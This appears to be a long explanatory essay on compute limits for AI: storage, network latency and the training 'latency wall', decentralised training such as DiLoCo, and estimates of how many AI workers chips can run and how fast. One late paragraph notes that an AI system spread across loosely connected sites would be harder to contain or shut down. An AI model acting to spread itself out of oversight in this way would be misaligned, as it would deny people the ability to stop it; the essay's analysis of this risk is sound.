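A full record of what an agent has done takes little storage. An agent that read and wrote 100 tokens a second continuously would produce about 13 GB in a year. But Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists a maximum of 1,048,576 tokens that the model can consider at once, and this agent would exceed that in under three hours. After that, it has to search its records for whatever seems relevant, and it may search for the wrong thing or misread what it finds.

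*Continual learning* means improving through experience without losing earlier abilities. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) distinguishes two ways an AI agent could do it. Training can change the model's weights, or the software around the model can save notes, past cases and working procedures and add them to the model's input later. Products such as Codex mostly use the second method. They follow set rules for what to save, although the agents have begun to choose some of it themselves.

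The exam tests the second method on 120 professional tasks. Each has five assignments, and the later ones build on what the agent should have learned from the earlier ones. The models' weights stayed fixed. The best system, Claude Code with the model Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. Giving agents feedback and a second try after a failure raised the pass rate by a median of 5.3 percentage points. An agent may fail the first assignment simply because the work is hard, and it then forfeits the other four, so these scores don't measure learning alone. But the agents had ample room for notes, so a lack of storage can't explain the result.

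Changing the weights can cause a different problem, called *catastrophic forgetting*. Researchers showed in 1989 that learning a new task can overwrite what a neural network knew before. One remedy, *replay*, mixes old examples in with the new ones. Storing the old examples is easy, but training on them again takes computing time. Replaying just 1% of Beam's training tokens would occupy its 6,144 GPUs for about four hours. Another remedy leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones for each new task. These methods reduce forgetting, but they have not yet produced a general AI system that learns from months of work the way an employee does.

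If agents learned by changing all their weights, storage would become a significant expense. A million agents based on Kimi K3, each with its own version of the weights, would need 1.56 million TB. The shortage of fast memory would be worse, because a GPU could no longer read one set of weights and use it for many agents at once. Giving each agent a small set of additional weights instead would avoid most of this. A set 0.1% of the model's size would take up only 1.6 GB.

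For a developer that can afford thousands of accelerators, storage is a bottleneck much less often than arithmetic or high-bandwidth memory. When it is, adding drives and connections in parallel usually fixes the problem. Storage is most likely to be a bottleneck when shared drives are slow, when a model trains on video, or when a service constantly restores agents' caches.

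## How do networks limit the size and speed of one AI system?

Training a leading AI model takes far more computing than one chip can do. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A single Rubin GPU working at 40% of its FP8 peak would need about 2,300 years for that. It would also run out of memory, since Beam's training state took up 7.7 TB, which would fill 27 such GPUs. Developers therefore split the work over thousands of chips, which must exchange results over a network. As more chips share the work, each spends more of its time on these exchanges, until extra chips no longer help.

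### Four ways to split a model

In each training step, a model processes a *batch* of text, calculates how each weight should change to improve its predictions (the *gradients*), and updates the weights. Engineers divide this work in four ways and usually combine several of them.

*Data parallelism* gives each group of chips a full copy of the model and a different part of the batch. At the end of each step, the groups add up their gradients so every copy changes in the same way. In this exchange, each group receives about two numbers for every weight in the model.

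*Tensor parallelism* divides each table of weights among several chips, so that they work on the same multiplication together. Each chip computes only part of the answer, and the chips have to combine their parts several times per layer before they can continue.

*Pipeline parallelism* puts different layers on different chips. Each chip passes its results for every token to the next chip, and the gradients later travel back the other way. This takes little traffic, but chips sit idle while they wait for work. If a whole batch passes through eight stages in one piece, only one stage works at a time and the chips waste seven-eighths of their time. With *p* stages and *m* pieces, the idle share is

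(p − 1) ÷ (p − 1 + m)

so cutting the batch into 32 pieces reduces it to 18%. Newer schedules can remove the gaps by filling them with work that no other chip is waiting for.

*Expert parallelism* places the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips. At each layer, a token's results travel to the chip that holds the expert chosen for it.

*Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) gives formulas for the traffic each method causes. The table applies them to a model with 100 layers and 120 billion weights, a batch of 4 million tokens, and an eight-way split. The expert row uses the same layers and assumes one expert per token.

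| Method | What crosses the network | How often | Numbers sent per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | Results for each token | At each boundary between stages | 0.7 trillion |
| Data | Gradients for all weights | Once per step | 1.7 trillion |
| Expert | Results for each token | At nearly every layer | 8.5 trillion |
| Tensor | Partial results of multiplications | Several times per layer | 140 trillion |

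Tensor parallelism causes about 80 times as much traffic as data parallelism, so engineers usually keep it inside a rack or server, where the links are fastest. But its traffic can grow more slowly than that of data parallelism as the number of chips rises, which makes it useful in very large clusters too.

Latency adds to the cost of each exchange. Janapa Reddi gives the time for N chips to add up M bytes of gradients by passing them around a ring:

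time = 2 × (N − 1)/N × M/B + 2 × (N − 1) × α

B is the bandwidth of each link and α is its latency. As the number of chips, N, grows, the bandwidth term hardly changes but the latency term keeps rising. With 1,000 chips and a latency of one microsecond, the latency term is 2 milliseconds, however little data the chips exchange. Connecting the chips in a better arrangement than a ring can avoid most of this growth, but every exchange still takes some minimum time.

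### The latency wall

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use that minimum to calculate the largest possible training run. They assume a three-month run, batches of 4 million tokens and a model with 100 layers. Each layer does two multiplications, and each multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds. About half of that time is the fixed overhead of running it on a GPU, and half is network delay. They also assume 20 training tokens per weight, a common rule.

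The layers have to run in order, first forwards to make predictions and then backwards to calculate the gradients. Each step therefore includes at least four multiplications per layer in sequence:

100 layers × 4 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds per step

Three months allow 2.2 billion such steps. At 4 million tokens each, the model can train on 8.8 × 10^15 tokens, enough for 4.4 × 10^14 weights. The usual formula for training then gives

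6 × (4.4 × 10^14) × (8.8 × 10^15) ≈ 2 × 10^31 FLOP

This is the *latency wall*. A company that bought more chips could not pass it, because the next step cannot start until the last one has finished. The limit follows a simple rule:

largest run ∝ (batch size ÷ layers × run time ÷ latency)²

The square appears because extra steps allow more training tokens, and more tokens justify a proportionally larger model. Squaring also makes the estimate sensitive to its inputs, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph trust the result only to within one or two orders of magnitude.

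Training becomes inefficient well before it reaches that limit. Adding chips gives each one a smaller piece of every matrix multiplication. If a piece shrinks by half in each of its three dimensions, its arithmetic falls to an eighth, but the data it needs falls only to a quarter. Chips with smaller pieces therefore spend more time waiting for data.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated clusters of NVIDIA GPUs to find where this starts to matter, using the best mix of the four methods at each scale. With H100s, utilisation fell below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain when training runs reached about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, or 7 × 10^28 for mixture-of-experts models. The older A100 reached 3 × 10^28 before this happened, because its network was faster relative to its arithmetic. Past this point, ten times as many chips do only about five times as much work. The simulation assumes that chips never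 fail, so real clusters would probably do worse.

In *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, its summary of the work, Epoch AI expected developers to reach these limits in about three years. In 2025, training Grok 4 still took only one-fortieth of 2 × 10^28 FLOP. If training runs grow fivefold a year, they will reach that level around the end of 2027.

### What current links change

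The H100 is now two generations old, but newer hardware raises the latency wall only by reducing latency, not through faster arithmetic or wider links. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* puts a network hop to one of NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks at under one microsecond. If each multiplication still has the fixed overhead of 4.5 microseconds that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured on an A100, the total latency falls from 9 microseconds to 5.5, and the wall rises to about 6 × 10^31 FLOP.

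Training runs can probably now be much larger before efficiency falls. NVLink now joins 72 GPUs instead of eight, so far less traffic uses the slower network between racks. Putting the Rubin rack's bandwidths and FP16 speed into Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified formula gives a threshold of roughly 6 × 10^31 to 8 × 10^31 FLOP. Latency would reduce utilisation earlier, at about 7 × 10^30 FLOP, because a schedule that keeps every chip busy makes each step three times as long as the minimum.

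Both figures are probably too high for real training. The bandwidth formula depends on the fourth power of arithmetic speed. If developers train in FP8 but the chips still exchange 16-bit numbers, the result drops to about 2 × 10^29 FLOP. The formulas also treat bandwidth and latency separately, although their delays add up. When Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated H100s with NVLink speeds between all chips, efficiency fell at 4 × 10^29 FLOP. A range of 10^29 to 10^30 FLOP seems reasonable for Rubin, or 200 to 2,000 times the computing that went into Grok 4. At 2024 rental prices for H100s, a run of 10^30 FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars, so cost may well limit training runs before the network does.

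### Could better training methods move the wall?

Larger batches are the most promising way to move it. A batch is only a sample of text, so the gradients from it are a noisy estimate of the best change to the weights. A bigger sample reduces the noise, but only up to a point. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph cite a formula from 2018:

progress per step = greatest possible progress ÷ (1 + noise scale ÷ batch size)

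When the batch equals the noise scale, a step makes half the greatest possible progress. A batch ten times as large raises that to 91%, so the developer processes ten times as much text for 1.8 times the progress. Researchers call the batch size at which this waste sets in the *critical batch size*. It grows as a model improves, because finding the remaining errors takes more text.

It is uncertain how fast batch size can grow with training compute. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that it rises with the sixth root of training FLOP, but results from DeepSeek suggested something closer to the cube root. When they used DeepSeek's rule in their simulation, the scale at which efficiency falls rose from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^33 FLOP, which they consider rather optimistic.

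Later evidence suggests that the critical batch size grows faster. Epoch AI cites work by Bergsma and colleagues in which it rises with roughly the square root of the number of training tokens. Extrapolating this to a run on 2,000 trillion tokens gives 1.1 billion tokens per batch. The same rule gives about 95 million for DeepSeek-V3, which trained on 14.8 trillion tokens with batches of up to 63 million, and about 120 million for Beam, which used about 50 million. Both developers used smaller batches than the rule gives, but still 12 to 16 times the 4 million tokens that the wall calculation assumes. These runs don't establish the limit, because a developer might exceed the critical size, accepting some waste to finish sooner, or might stop short of it.

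With batches of 63 million tokens and everything else unchanged, the latency wall would rise 250-fold to about 6 × 10^33 FLOP. But DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, and the formula gives a lower limit for such models. With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, the wall would be near 2 × 10^36 FLOP. Training at that scale on present hardware would take more energy than the world uses in a year, so energy would limit training before latency did.

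Shallower models would also help. Halving the number of layers would raise the wall fourfold, but nobody has published good evidence on how much ability a model loses by being wide and shallow. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph fitted a trend to language models from 2022, in which models ten times larger had about 1.9 times as many layers. By that trend, the model at the wall would have around 800 layers. They still assume 100 layers because they expect batches to grow about as fast as depth, which would leave the ratio between the two unchanged.

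Kimi K2.5 has a trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them per token. Its 61 layers are close to the 60 that the trend predicts for 32 billion weights, and far fewer than the roughly 150 it predicts for a trillion. Mixture-of-experts designs may let models grow without getting deeper, or depth may follow the number of weights used per token.

Better hardware could also lower the latency. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think a tenfold cut is about the most that technology similar to today's allows, because it would leave 0.9 microseconds, only a few times longer than a single read from a GPU's memory. That cut would raise the wall a hundredfold. Designers would have to improve bandwidth as well as latency to keep training efficient. In the H100 simulation, a tenfold cut in latency alone moved the point where efficiency falls from 2 × 10^28 to 10^29, and NVLink speeds throughout the network alone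 moved it to 4 × 10^29. Both changes together moved it to 5 × 10^31.

### Signal delay from chip to continent

The speed of light limits how far apart the chips can be. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so it takes 5 microseconds to cover a kilometre. The last column shows the delay for 400 sequential exchanges, the number in each step of the wall calculation.

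| Distance | One-way delay | 400 exchanges in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Across a chip (3 cm) | 0.2 nanoseconds | 80 nanoseconds |
| Across a rack (2 m) | 10 nanoseconds | 4 microseconds |
| Across a hall (300 m) | 1.5 microseconds | 0.6 milliseconds |
| Between distant cities (1,000 km) | 5 milliseconds | 2 seconds |
| Across a continent (4,800 km) | 24 milliseconds | 9.6 seconds |

Electronics cause most of the delay inside a hall, and engineers can still improve them, but distance causes almost all of the delay between cities. Even if light travelled through the cables as fast as in a vacuum, that delay would fall by only a third. Tensor parallelism across a continent is therefore unworkable, because the chips would wait several seconds in every step. Data parallelism needs only one exchange per step, so it can work over these distances if the steps are long enough.

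### Training across distant sites

Epoch AI worked out a plan for a continental training run that divides 10 gigawatts of chips among 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The sites would train a model with 72 trillion weights on 2,000 trillion tokens in about 100 days. With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, each step would take 4.8 seconds.

The sites must then combine their gradients in about a quarter of a second to add no more than 5% to the training time. Signal delay takes up only about a tenth of that. This requires a bandwidth of 6 petabits per second between neighbouring sites, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that this network would cost $410 million, compared with over $200 billion for the buildings and chips.

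The plan depends heavily on the large batch. With DeepSeek-V3's batch of 63 million tokens, each step would last only 0.27 seconds, and a 0.22-second exchange would nearly double the training time unless the chips kept computing during the exchange. Shorter trials suggest that the basic approach works. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and NVIDIA tested the training of a 340-billion-weight model at two sites 1,000 kilometres apart. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get the power, because a spread-out run is harder to manage and has more links that can fail.

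A method called DiLoCo, for "distributed low-communication", avoids most of the traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. The sites then average the changes in their weights and use the result to update a shared model. Synchronising every 500 steps cuts the average traffic 500-fold. A later version sends the weights in fragments at different times while training continues, so the network never has to carry the whole model at once.

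Google's newest version also stops the sites from waiting for one another. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026), a central program merges the weights from whichever sites are ready and gives more influence to those that have processed more text. A site that breaks down misses some updates and catches up later. The paper reports that simulated training across eight data centres needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for ordinary data parallelism. Google also trained a real 12-billion-weight model across four regions of the United States, using links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

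Looser connections also help when chips fail. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, eight separate groups spent 88% of their time on useful work. The fairer comparison is with a system that carries on with the remaining chips after a failure, which reached 58%. Douillard compares the 88% with 27% for conventional training, but that system halts the whole cluster at every failure.

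### What loose connections cost

Google found almost no loss of quality. Its models averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for conventional training. Douillard and colleagues report that the two methods performed about equally well in models of up to 9 billion weights. But a modest loss could easily go unnoticed in average benchmark scores, because two conventional runs that differed only in their simulated failures scored 0.4 points apart on text.

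Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which going from one DiLoCo site to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the training compute. If the loss keeps growing in the same way, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single cluster to get the same result. Google's newer merging method may have reduced this loss, but nobody has shown that for thousands of sites or for a model as large as the leading ones.

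Some developers train models over the ordinary internet, on computers with many owners. A home connection typically uploads about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI calculates that training DeepSeek-V3 at that rate with ordinary data parallelism would take 5,000 years. DiLoCo and compressed gradients make it practical to train smaller models this way. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion weights, took 6 × 10^22 FLOP to train. The contributors' computers trained separately for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent seven minutes synchronising.

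By December 2025, the largest training runs over the internet had used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the compute used in the largest conventional runs. Covenant AI was training a model with 72 billion weights at the time. Since 2020, the compute used in internet-based runs had grown about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold a year for the leading companies. Epoch AI thinks better compression could keep bandwidth from stopping this growth, but doubts that such projects will gather enough chips to catch up this decade.

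Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, is easier to spread across computers joined by slow links. Most of the work is generating attempts, which each computer can do alone with a slightly outdated copy of the model. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used four times as much computing to generate attempts as to update the weights. As developers shift more of their training to reinforcement learning, slow links between sites will limit them less.

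### One tightly connected mind or many loosely connected ones

When a trained model runs on several chips, they also have to exchange results for every token it generates. Suppose tensor parallelism splits each of Kimi K2.5's 61 layers between two cities 1,000 kilometres apart, with two exchanges per layer. Signal delay alone would add 0.6 seconds per token. Placing half the layers in each city would need only one round trip per token, which takes 10 milliseconds and still limits a single sequence of text to 100 tokens per second. Across a 300-metre hall, the same 122 exchanges would add only about 0.2 milliseconds of cable delay per token.

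A fast AI system therefore has to be compact, but a compact machine can hold a very large model. If none of its high-bandwidth memory is set aside for the KV cache, one Rubin rack can hold about 40 trillion 4-bit weights, nearly 15 times as many as Kimi K3 has. A quality superintelligence would need more than one building only if it were thousands of times larger than today's models, or if no single site could supply enough chips and power to train it.

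The members of a collective superintelligence could be much further apart. An AI that writes 100 tokens per second takes ten seconds to write a 1,000-token message, but the message is only about 4 kilobytes and crosses a continent in 24 milliseconds. Copies of the same model could also pool what they learn, as the sites do in DiLoCo. Based on Google's 12-billion-weight run, a model with a trillion weights that synchronised as often would need roughly 200 to 400 gigabits per second between sites, which is less than one channel of a modern long-distance fibre carries.

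An AI system spread across loosely connected sites would be harder to contain. Large single sites are easier to regulate because, as *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out, they are easy to detect and belong to a few companies. But a loosely connected system could keep running after losing a site, just as Google's kept training when its engineers deliberately removed whole groups of chips. To stop such a system, the authorities would have to find and disable nearly all of its sites, or cut the links between them and deal with each part separately.

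## How many AI workers can today's chips run, and how fast can they think?

A simple formula gives the number of AI workers that a stock of chips can run:

workers = (accelerators × tokens per second from each) ÷ (tokens per second that one human-equivalent worker uses)

NVIDIA's newest chips at the end of 2025 could run between about 5 million and 7 billion AI workers, depending on the inputs to the estimate. About 100 million seems most plausible, counting only tasks that current models can do. Each worker's speed is easier to establish, because people have measured how fast models write. The fastest services produce text about a hundred times as fast as a person thinks, if a token of AI text counts as three quarters of a word of human thought.

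### From chips to tokens

The first two inputs come from Epoch AI's compute-crunch study, which assumes that all 1.9 million GB200 and 1.5 million GB300 accelerators run Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights. These accelerators provide about 40% of the world's AI computing power. The study also assumes that each user gets at least 35 tokens per second, and that each request has 8,000, 25,000 or 128,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

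With the shortest input, a rack of 72 GB200s takes about a millisecond of arithmetic to process each user's input. To write the 1,000 tokens of output, it must read the weights 1,000 times, which takes 868 milliseconds however many users share the reads, plus half a millisecond per user to read the KV caches. The rack can process one batch's input while it reads memory for another batch's output. Adding users therefore raises total output until there are about 870 of them, when arithmetic becomes the limit. With inputs of 25,000 tokens, arithmetic becomes the limit at only 130 users.

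In theory, a rack could write over 600,000 tokens per second. Epoch AI compared its calculations with 111 test runs of the similar Kimi K2.5. The calculations fit the test runs best with chips reaching 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, plus a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. Those losses reduce the rack's output to about 400,000 tokens per second, or 5,600 per GPU.

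3.4 million GPUs × 5,600 tokens per second ≈ 19 billion tokens per second

The study rounds this to 20 billion, and its estimate falls to 500 million with inputs of 128,000 tokens. But the second figure is probably too low for AI agents. The study assumes that the chips reprocess the whole input for every 1,000 tokens they write, which by the usual formulas takes over nine-tenths of the arithmetic at that length. If an agent's KV cache is kept between turns, the chips skip most of that work and could probably produce several times as many tokens.

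### From tokens to workers

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* converts tokens to workers in two ways. The first uses the speed of human thought, roughly 380 words per minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. The second counts the tokens a model uses to finish a real task. In tests by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems on software tasks of known length, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, which is 0.8 to 8 million tokens for a day's work. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a blog post, uses 57.6 million tokens per 160-hour month, or 2.9 million per day, which is within the METR range.

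The table divides the compute-crunch study's supply by these figures. Chips run around the clock, so a day's supply is 24 hours of tokens, while each worker does eight hours of work a day.

| Tokens per worker per day | Workers at 0.5 billion tokens/s | Workers at 20 billion tokens/s |
|---|---|---|
| 240,000 (human thinking speed) | 180 million | 7.2 billion |
| 800,000 (METR tasks, low) | 54 million | 2.2 billion |
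| 8 million (METR tasks, high) | 5 million | 220 million |

The lower two rows are a better guide because they are based on finished work. If the chips supply 3 billion tokens per second and each worker uses 2.5 million tokens per working day, both near the middle of their ranges, the chips could run about 100 million workers.

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI alone had the equivalent of 480,000 H100s for inference and generated about 19 trillion tokens a day. Dividing that output by human thinking speed gives 80 million AI workers, and dividing it by the METR figures gives 2.4 to 24 million. Epoch AI combined the methods to reach an estimate of 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to 300 million.

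Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's total at 1.74 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with roughly half of its computing that year going to inference. At the same output per chip, that half could run about 13 million AI workers, up from the 7 million estimated earlier. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide. At the same rate, those chips could run 175 to 230 million workers if they did nothing else.

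A third estimate starts from prices. Milkweed's *Compute as People* calculates that half an hour on an H100 does the work of one hour of expert labour, on tasks that models can already do. At that rate, 16 million H100-equivalents running day and night would do the work of about 96 million people working eight hours a day. The newsletter compares its own total, based on the smaller stock of chips in 2024, with roughly a billion human knowledge workers.

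The blog post on digital employees estimates that there were only 6.8 million AI workers worldwide in early 2026. One of its methods divides the revenue of AI companies, about $90 billion a year, by the cost of the tokens a worker uses. This method measures the AI labour customers buy, which can be far less than the chips could supply.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) provides projections for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development. Dean expects the leading company to use 6% of its computing capacity to run its AI researchers. In his table, that runs 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second each in early 2027, and 600,000 at 430 each by the end of the year. The year-end output equals that of 93 million workers at human thinking speed, or about 3 million workers producing 8 million tokens per day each. His summary instead gives a million copies at 500 words per second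 each, which is about 2.6 times the table's year-end output in tokens.

### Which inputs matter most

| Input | Values compared | Effect on the number of workers |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per working day | 240,000 or 8 million | 33-fold |
| Length of input | 8,000 or 128,000 tokens | 40-fold |
| Chips counted | OpenAI's for inference in 2025, or all those operating at its end | 25- to 33-fold |
| Definition of a worker | Tokens, or the brain's FLOP/s | 70-fold |
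| Date | Two years of growth in supply at 3.4-fold a year | 12-fold |

The brain-based definition gives the smallest population. OpenAI's inference chips could do about 10^25 FLOP a day in 2025, enough for only about 100,000 workers at Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s per brain. (Epoch AI says this is 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million, but the ratio is only about 70.) The two methods give different results because GPT-5 probably uses 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, so writing at the speed of human thought would take at most about 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, 1/200 of Carlsmith's figure. Either a brain does more thinking per word, or matching it on these tasks takes much less computing than Carlsmith estimated.

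The choice of model affects the number of workers less than the inputs in the table do. GPT-5.5 is a stronger model than Kimi K2.6 and costs 7.5 times as much per token. If GPT-5.5's price is twice its running cost, as Epoch AI guesses, each token takes nearly four times as much computing as one from Kimi K2.6, and the chips could run about a quarter as many workers.

### Would anyone use that many tokens?

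The compute-crunch study puts current demand between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. Both figures assume that every software engineer who uses AI daily, about 14 million people, uses as many tokens as staff at a large technology company. The lower estimate is based on Meta, whose employees average about a million output tokens a day. The upper estimate is based on Apple, where some engineers may spend up to $300 a day, enough to buy 25 million tokens from Kimi K2.6. But $300 is a cap, and most engineers probably use less, so the upper estimate is likely too high for now.

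Token use at Google and across the industry has grown about tenfold a year, while the study's projection for supply, with a fixed model, is 3.4-fold growth a year. At those rates, a fivefold surplus of supply would disappear in a year and a half. Agents that work with long texts could face a shortage sooner, because 4 billion tokens per second is already eight times the study's estimate of what the chips can supply at that length. A shortage would raise the price of large models and limit them to the most valuable work, so the number of AI workers would depend on budgets as well as chips.

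### Trading numbers for speed

A chip can run many slow copies of a model or a few fast ones. Every copy in a batch adds cache reads, arithmetic and network traffic to each step, so an operator who wants faster answers serves fewer users at once and pays more for each token.

*Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites an experiment in which raising the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 48 cut the cost per token by a factor of 2.6. On the same hardware, each user would get tokens about 2.3 times more slowly.

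Running a model near its maximum speed costs much more per token and sharply reduces how many users the same chips can serve. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, modelled how fast H100s can serve a model at each cost. He calculates that DeepSeek-V3 would be most economical to serve with 54 GPUs handling 247 users at about 116 tokens per second each, for $1.10 per million tokens. He puts its maximum speed at 215 tokens per second, with 14 GPUs serving a single user. At his rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to about $36 per million tokens. Less than doubling the speed therefore multiplies the cost by about 33, and the 54 GPUs can serve only three or four users at once instead of 247.

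Dean's forecast is more favorable. With a thousand of the inference chips he expects in 2027, a company could run 440,000 copies of a model with 10 trillion weights, each at 45 tokens per second. If it spread each set of weights over ten chips and cut the batch size to ten, it could run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each, which is 30 times as fast but reduces total output 15-fold.

But the fast option assumes that communication between the ten chips causes no delay. Dean's model has 250 layers, and Erdil counts four exchanges of results per layer, or 1,000 per token. Even at one microsecond each, these would take a millisecond, which limits the model to 1,000 tokens per second without counting the time to read weights. With the 6.8 microseconds that Erdil uses as the minimum for an exchange on H100s, the limit is about 150 tokens per second.

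### What limits the fastest thought

Without such delays, Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* explains, an operator could keep quadrupling speed for each doubling of the cost per token by spreading the model over more GPUs. In a simple version of Erdil's model, the time per token for a lone user is

layers × 4 × 2 microseconds × (√N − 1) + (size of weights) ÷ (N × memory bandwidth)

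The first term is the time N GPUs spend exchanging results, which grows with N. The second is the time they spend reading weights, which shrinks as N increases. The table shows the formula's results for Llama 3 70B with 16-bit weights on H100s.

| GPUs | Exchanging results | Reading weights | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 ms | 5.3 ms | 155 |
| 26 | 2.6 ms | 1.6 ms | 234 |
| 100 | 5.8 ms | 0.4 ms | 162 |

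Beyond 26 GPUs, adding more makes the model slower. Near the optimum, doubling memory bandwidth cuts the time per token by about 20%, while halving the delay of each exchange between GPUs cuts it by 37%. In Erdil's fuller model, the top speed for Llama 3 70B at 8 bits rises only from 105 tokens per second on V100s to 152 on H100s, two generations later. Speculative decoding can roughly double a large model's speed at about the same cost.

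Larger models also think more slowly. Erdil finds that the top speed of a model that uses all its weights for every token falls with roughly the square root of its size. Google's PaLM models fit this rule well. Their best times per token were 4 milliseconds at 8 billion weights, 13 milliseconds at 62 billion and 32 milliseconds at 540 billion.

Special hardware can make AI services much faster. Miller (2026), in *Cerebras Systems Unveils Groundbreaking AI Performance Benchmark*, reports that Cerebras ran Kimi K2.6 at 981 tokens per second, 6.7 times as fast as the best GPU service and 23 times the average. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announces a Cerebras-based service for GPT-5.6 Sol that generates up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times its standard speed. Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) claims that the extra speed does not reduce quality, but both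 companies are describing their own product. The last column below divides each speed by 8.4 tokens per second, the equivalent of 380 words per minute.

| Service | Tokens per second | Multiple of human thinking speed |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, average GPU service | 43 | 5 |
| Kimi K2.6, fastest GPU service | 146 | 17 |
| Kimi K2.6, Cerebras | 981 | 117 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | about 54 | 6 |
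| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 89 |

Models could run faster, but probably not a million times faster. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think 0.9 microseconds per multiplication is about the best that technology like today's could achieve. At that speed, a model with 61 layers and four multiplications per layer would need at least 0.22 milliseconds per pass. That allows about 4,500 tokens per second, or 14,000 if speculative decoding yields three tokens per pass. By the table's measure, this is 540 to 1,600 times human thinking speed. Higher speeds would require shallower models, more tokens per pass, or a different kind of hardware.

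### How much thought is in a token?

These multiples overstate how much faster an AI gets work done. If GPT-5.6 Sol needed as many tokens as GPT-5 did for METR's tasks, work that takes a person an hour would take it half an hour to five hours at standard speed. At Ultrafast speed, it would take 2 to 22 minutes, making it 3 to 27 times as fast as a person. Waiting for programs to run or for people to reply would add to these times.

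*The Reasoning Tax* (2026) analyses 151 model runs on seven benchmarks and reports that models trained to reason at length may write orders of magnitude more tokens than ordinary ones on the same benchmark. The extra tokens improved results more on problems that require a chain of steps than on those that mostly test recall. A model that doubles its token rate may therefore be thinking twice as fast or just adding unnecessary tokens. Token counts can also understate ability, since GPT-5 translates a text with far fewer tokens than it would take to write out a human translator's thoughts.

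*AI energy forecasts may be missing large-scale inference*, a forum post, says that these forecasts depend on how many tokens a unit of useful work takes, which is poorly measured. That number also changes quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, so any count of AI workers per chip is soon out of date.

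### Many copies or one fast mind?

Jacob Cannell, who argues that the brain is close to the physical limits on efficiency, thinks GPUs cannot run a brain-sized mind much faster than a brain. He estimates that a GPU does about as many operations per second as a brain but has roughly a thousandth of the memory and memory bandwidth, so a brain-sized network has to be spread over about 1,000 GPUs. Together, those GPUs can do enough operations for 1,000 brains, and all the copies can share each read of the weights, so the group can run 1,000 copies of one mind at about human speed. A million GPUs would make a thousand such groups, but each mind would still think at the same speed.

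Cannell is right about the copies. In the compute-crunch study, one rack serves about 870 users of Kimi K2.6 before arithmetic becomes the limit, so an operator who can run one copy can usually run hundreds.

His claim about speed is wrong for the models people use now. Kimi K2.6 writes at 17 times human thinking speed on the best GPU service and 117 times on Cerebras. But the model has about a hundredth as many weights as the brain has synapses, and it uses a small fraction of those weights for each token.

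Cannell may be about right for a network with 10^14 weights that uses all of them on every pass. Scaling down Llama 3 70B's 234 tokens per second by the square-root rule gives 6 tokens per second on H100s. Rubin's faster memory and one-byte weights would raise that to about 14, less than twice human thinking speed. This is a long extrapolation, and it counts one pass through the weights as one token. If a brain-like network needed one pass for each hundredth of a second of brain activity, it would run seven times slower than a person at 14 passes per second. Cannell's argument therefore depends on whether human-level thought needs a network that is as large as the brain and fully active at every step. The success of much smaller, sparser models suggests that it doesn't, at least for the tasks they can do.

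Some of Cannell's critics replied that electricity is under a tenth of the cost of computing, so developers can use power-hungry hardware whenever it is faster. The Cerebras results support this, although spending more cannot remove the delays between chips. Cannell expects that chips that compute where they store their weights, as synapses do, will eventually run brain-sized networks at high speed. In his example, such chips could run 1,000 different minds at 100 times human speed for the price of running 1,000 identical minds at human speed on GPUs.

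Another critic disputed that a large number of human-speed copies would be reassuring. The critic pointed out that SpaceX's employees can build rockets and an equally large group of 14-year-olds can't, even though both groups use about the same number of calories. Cannell agreed that differences in knowledge and training matter, and added that a few minds larger and more experienced than any human might have a strong advantage over a crowd of ordinary ones.

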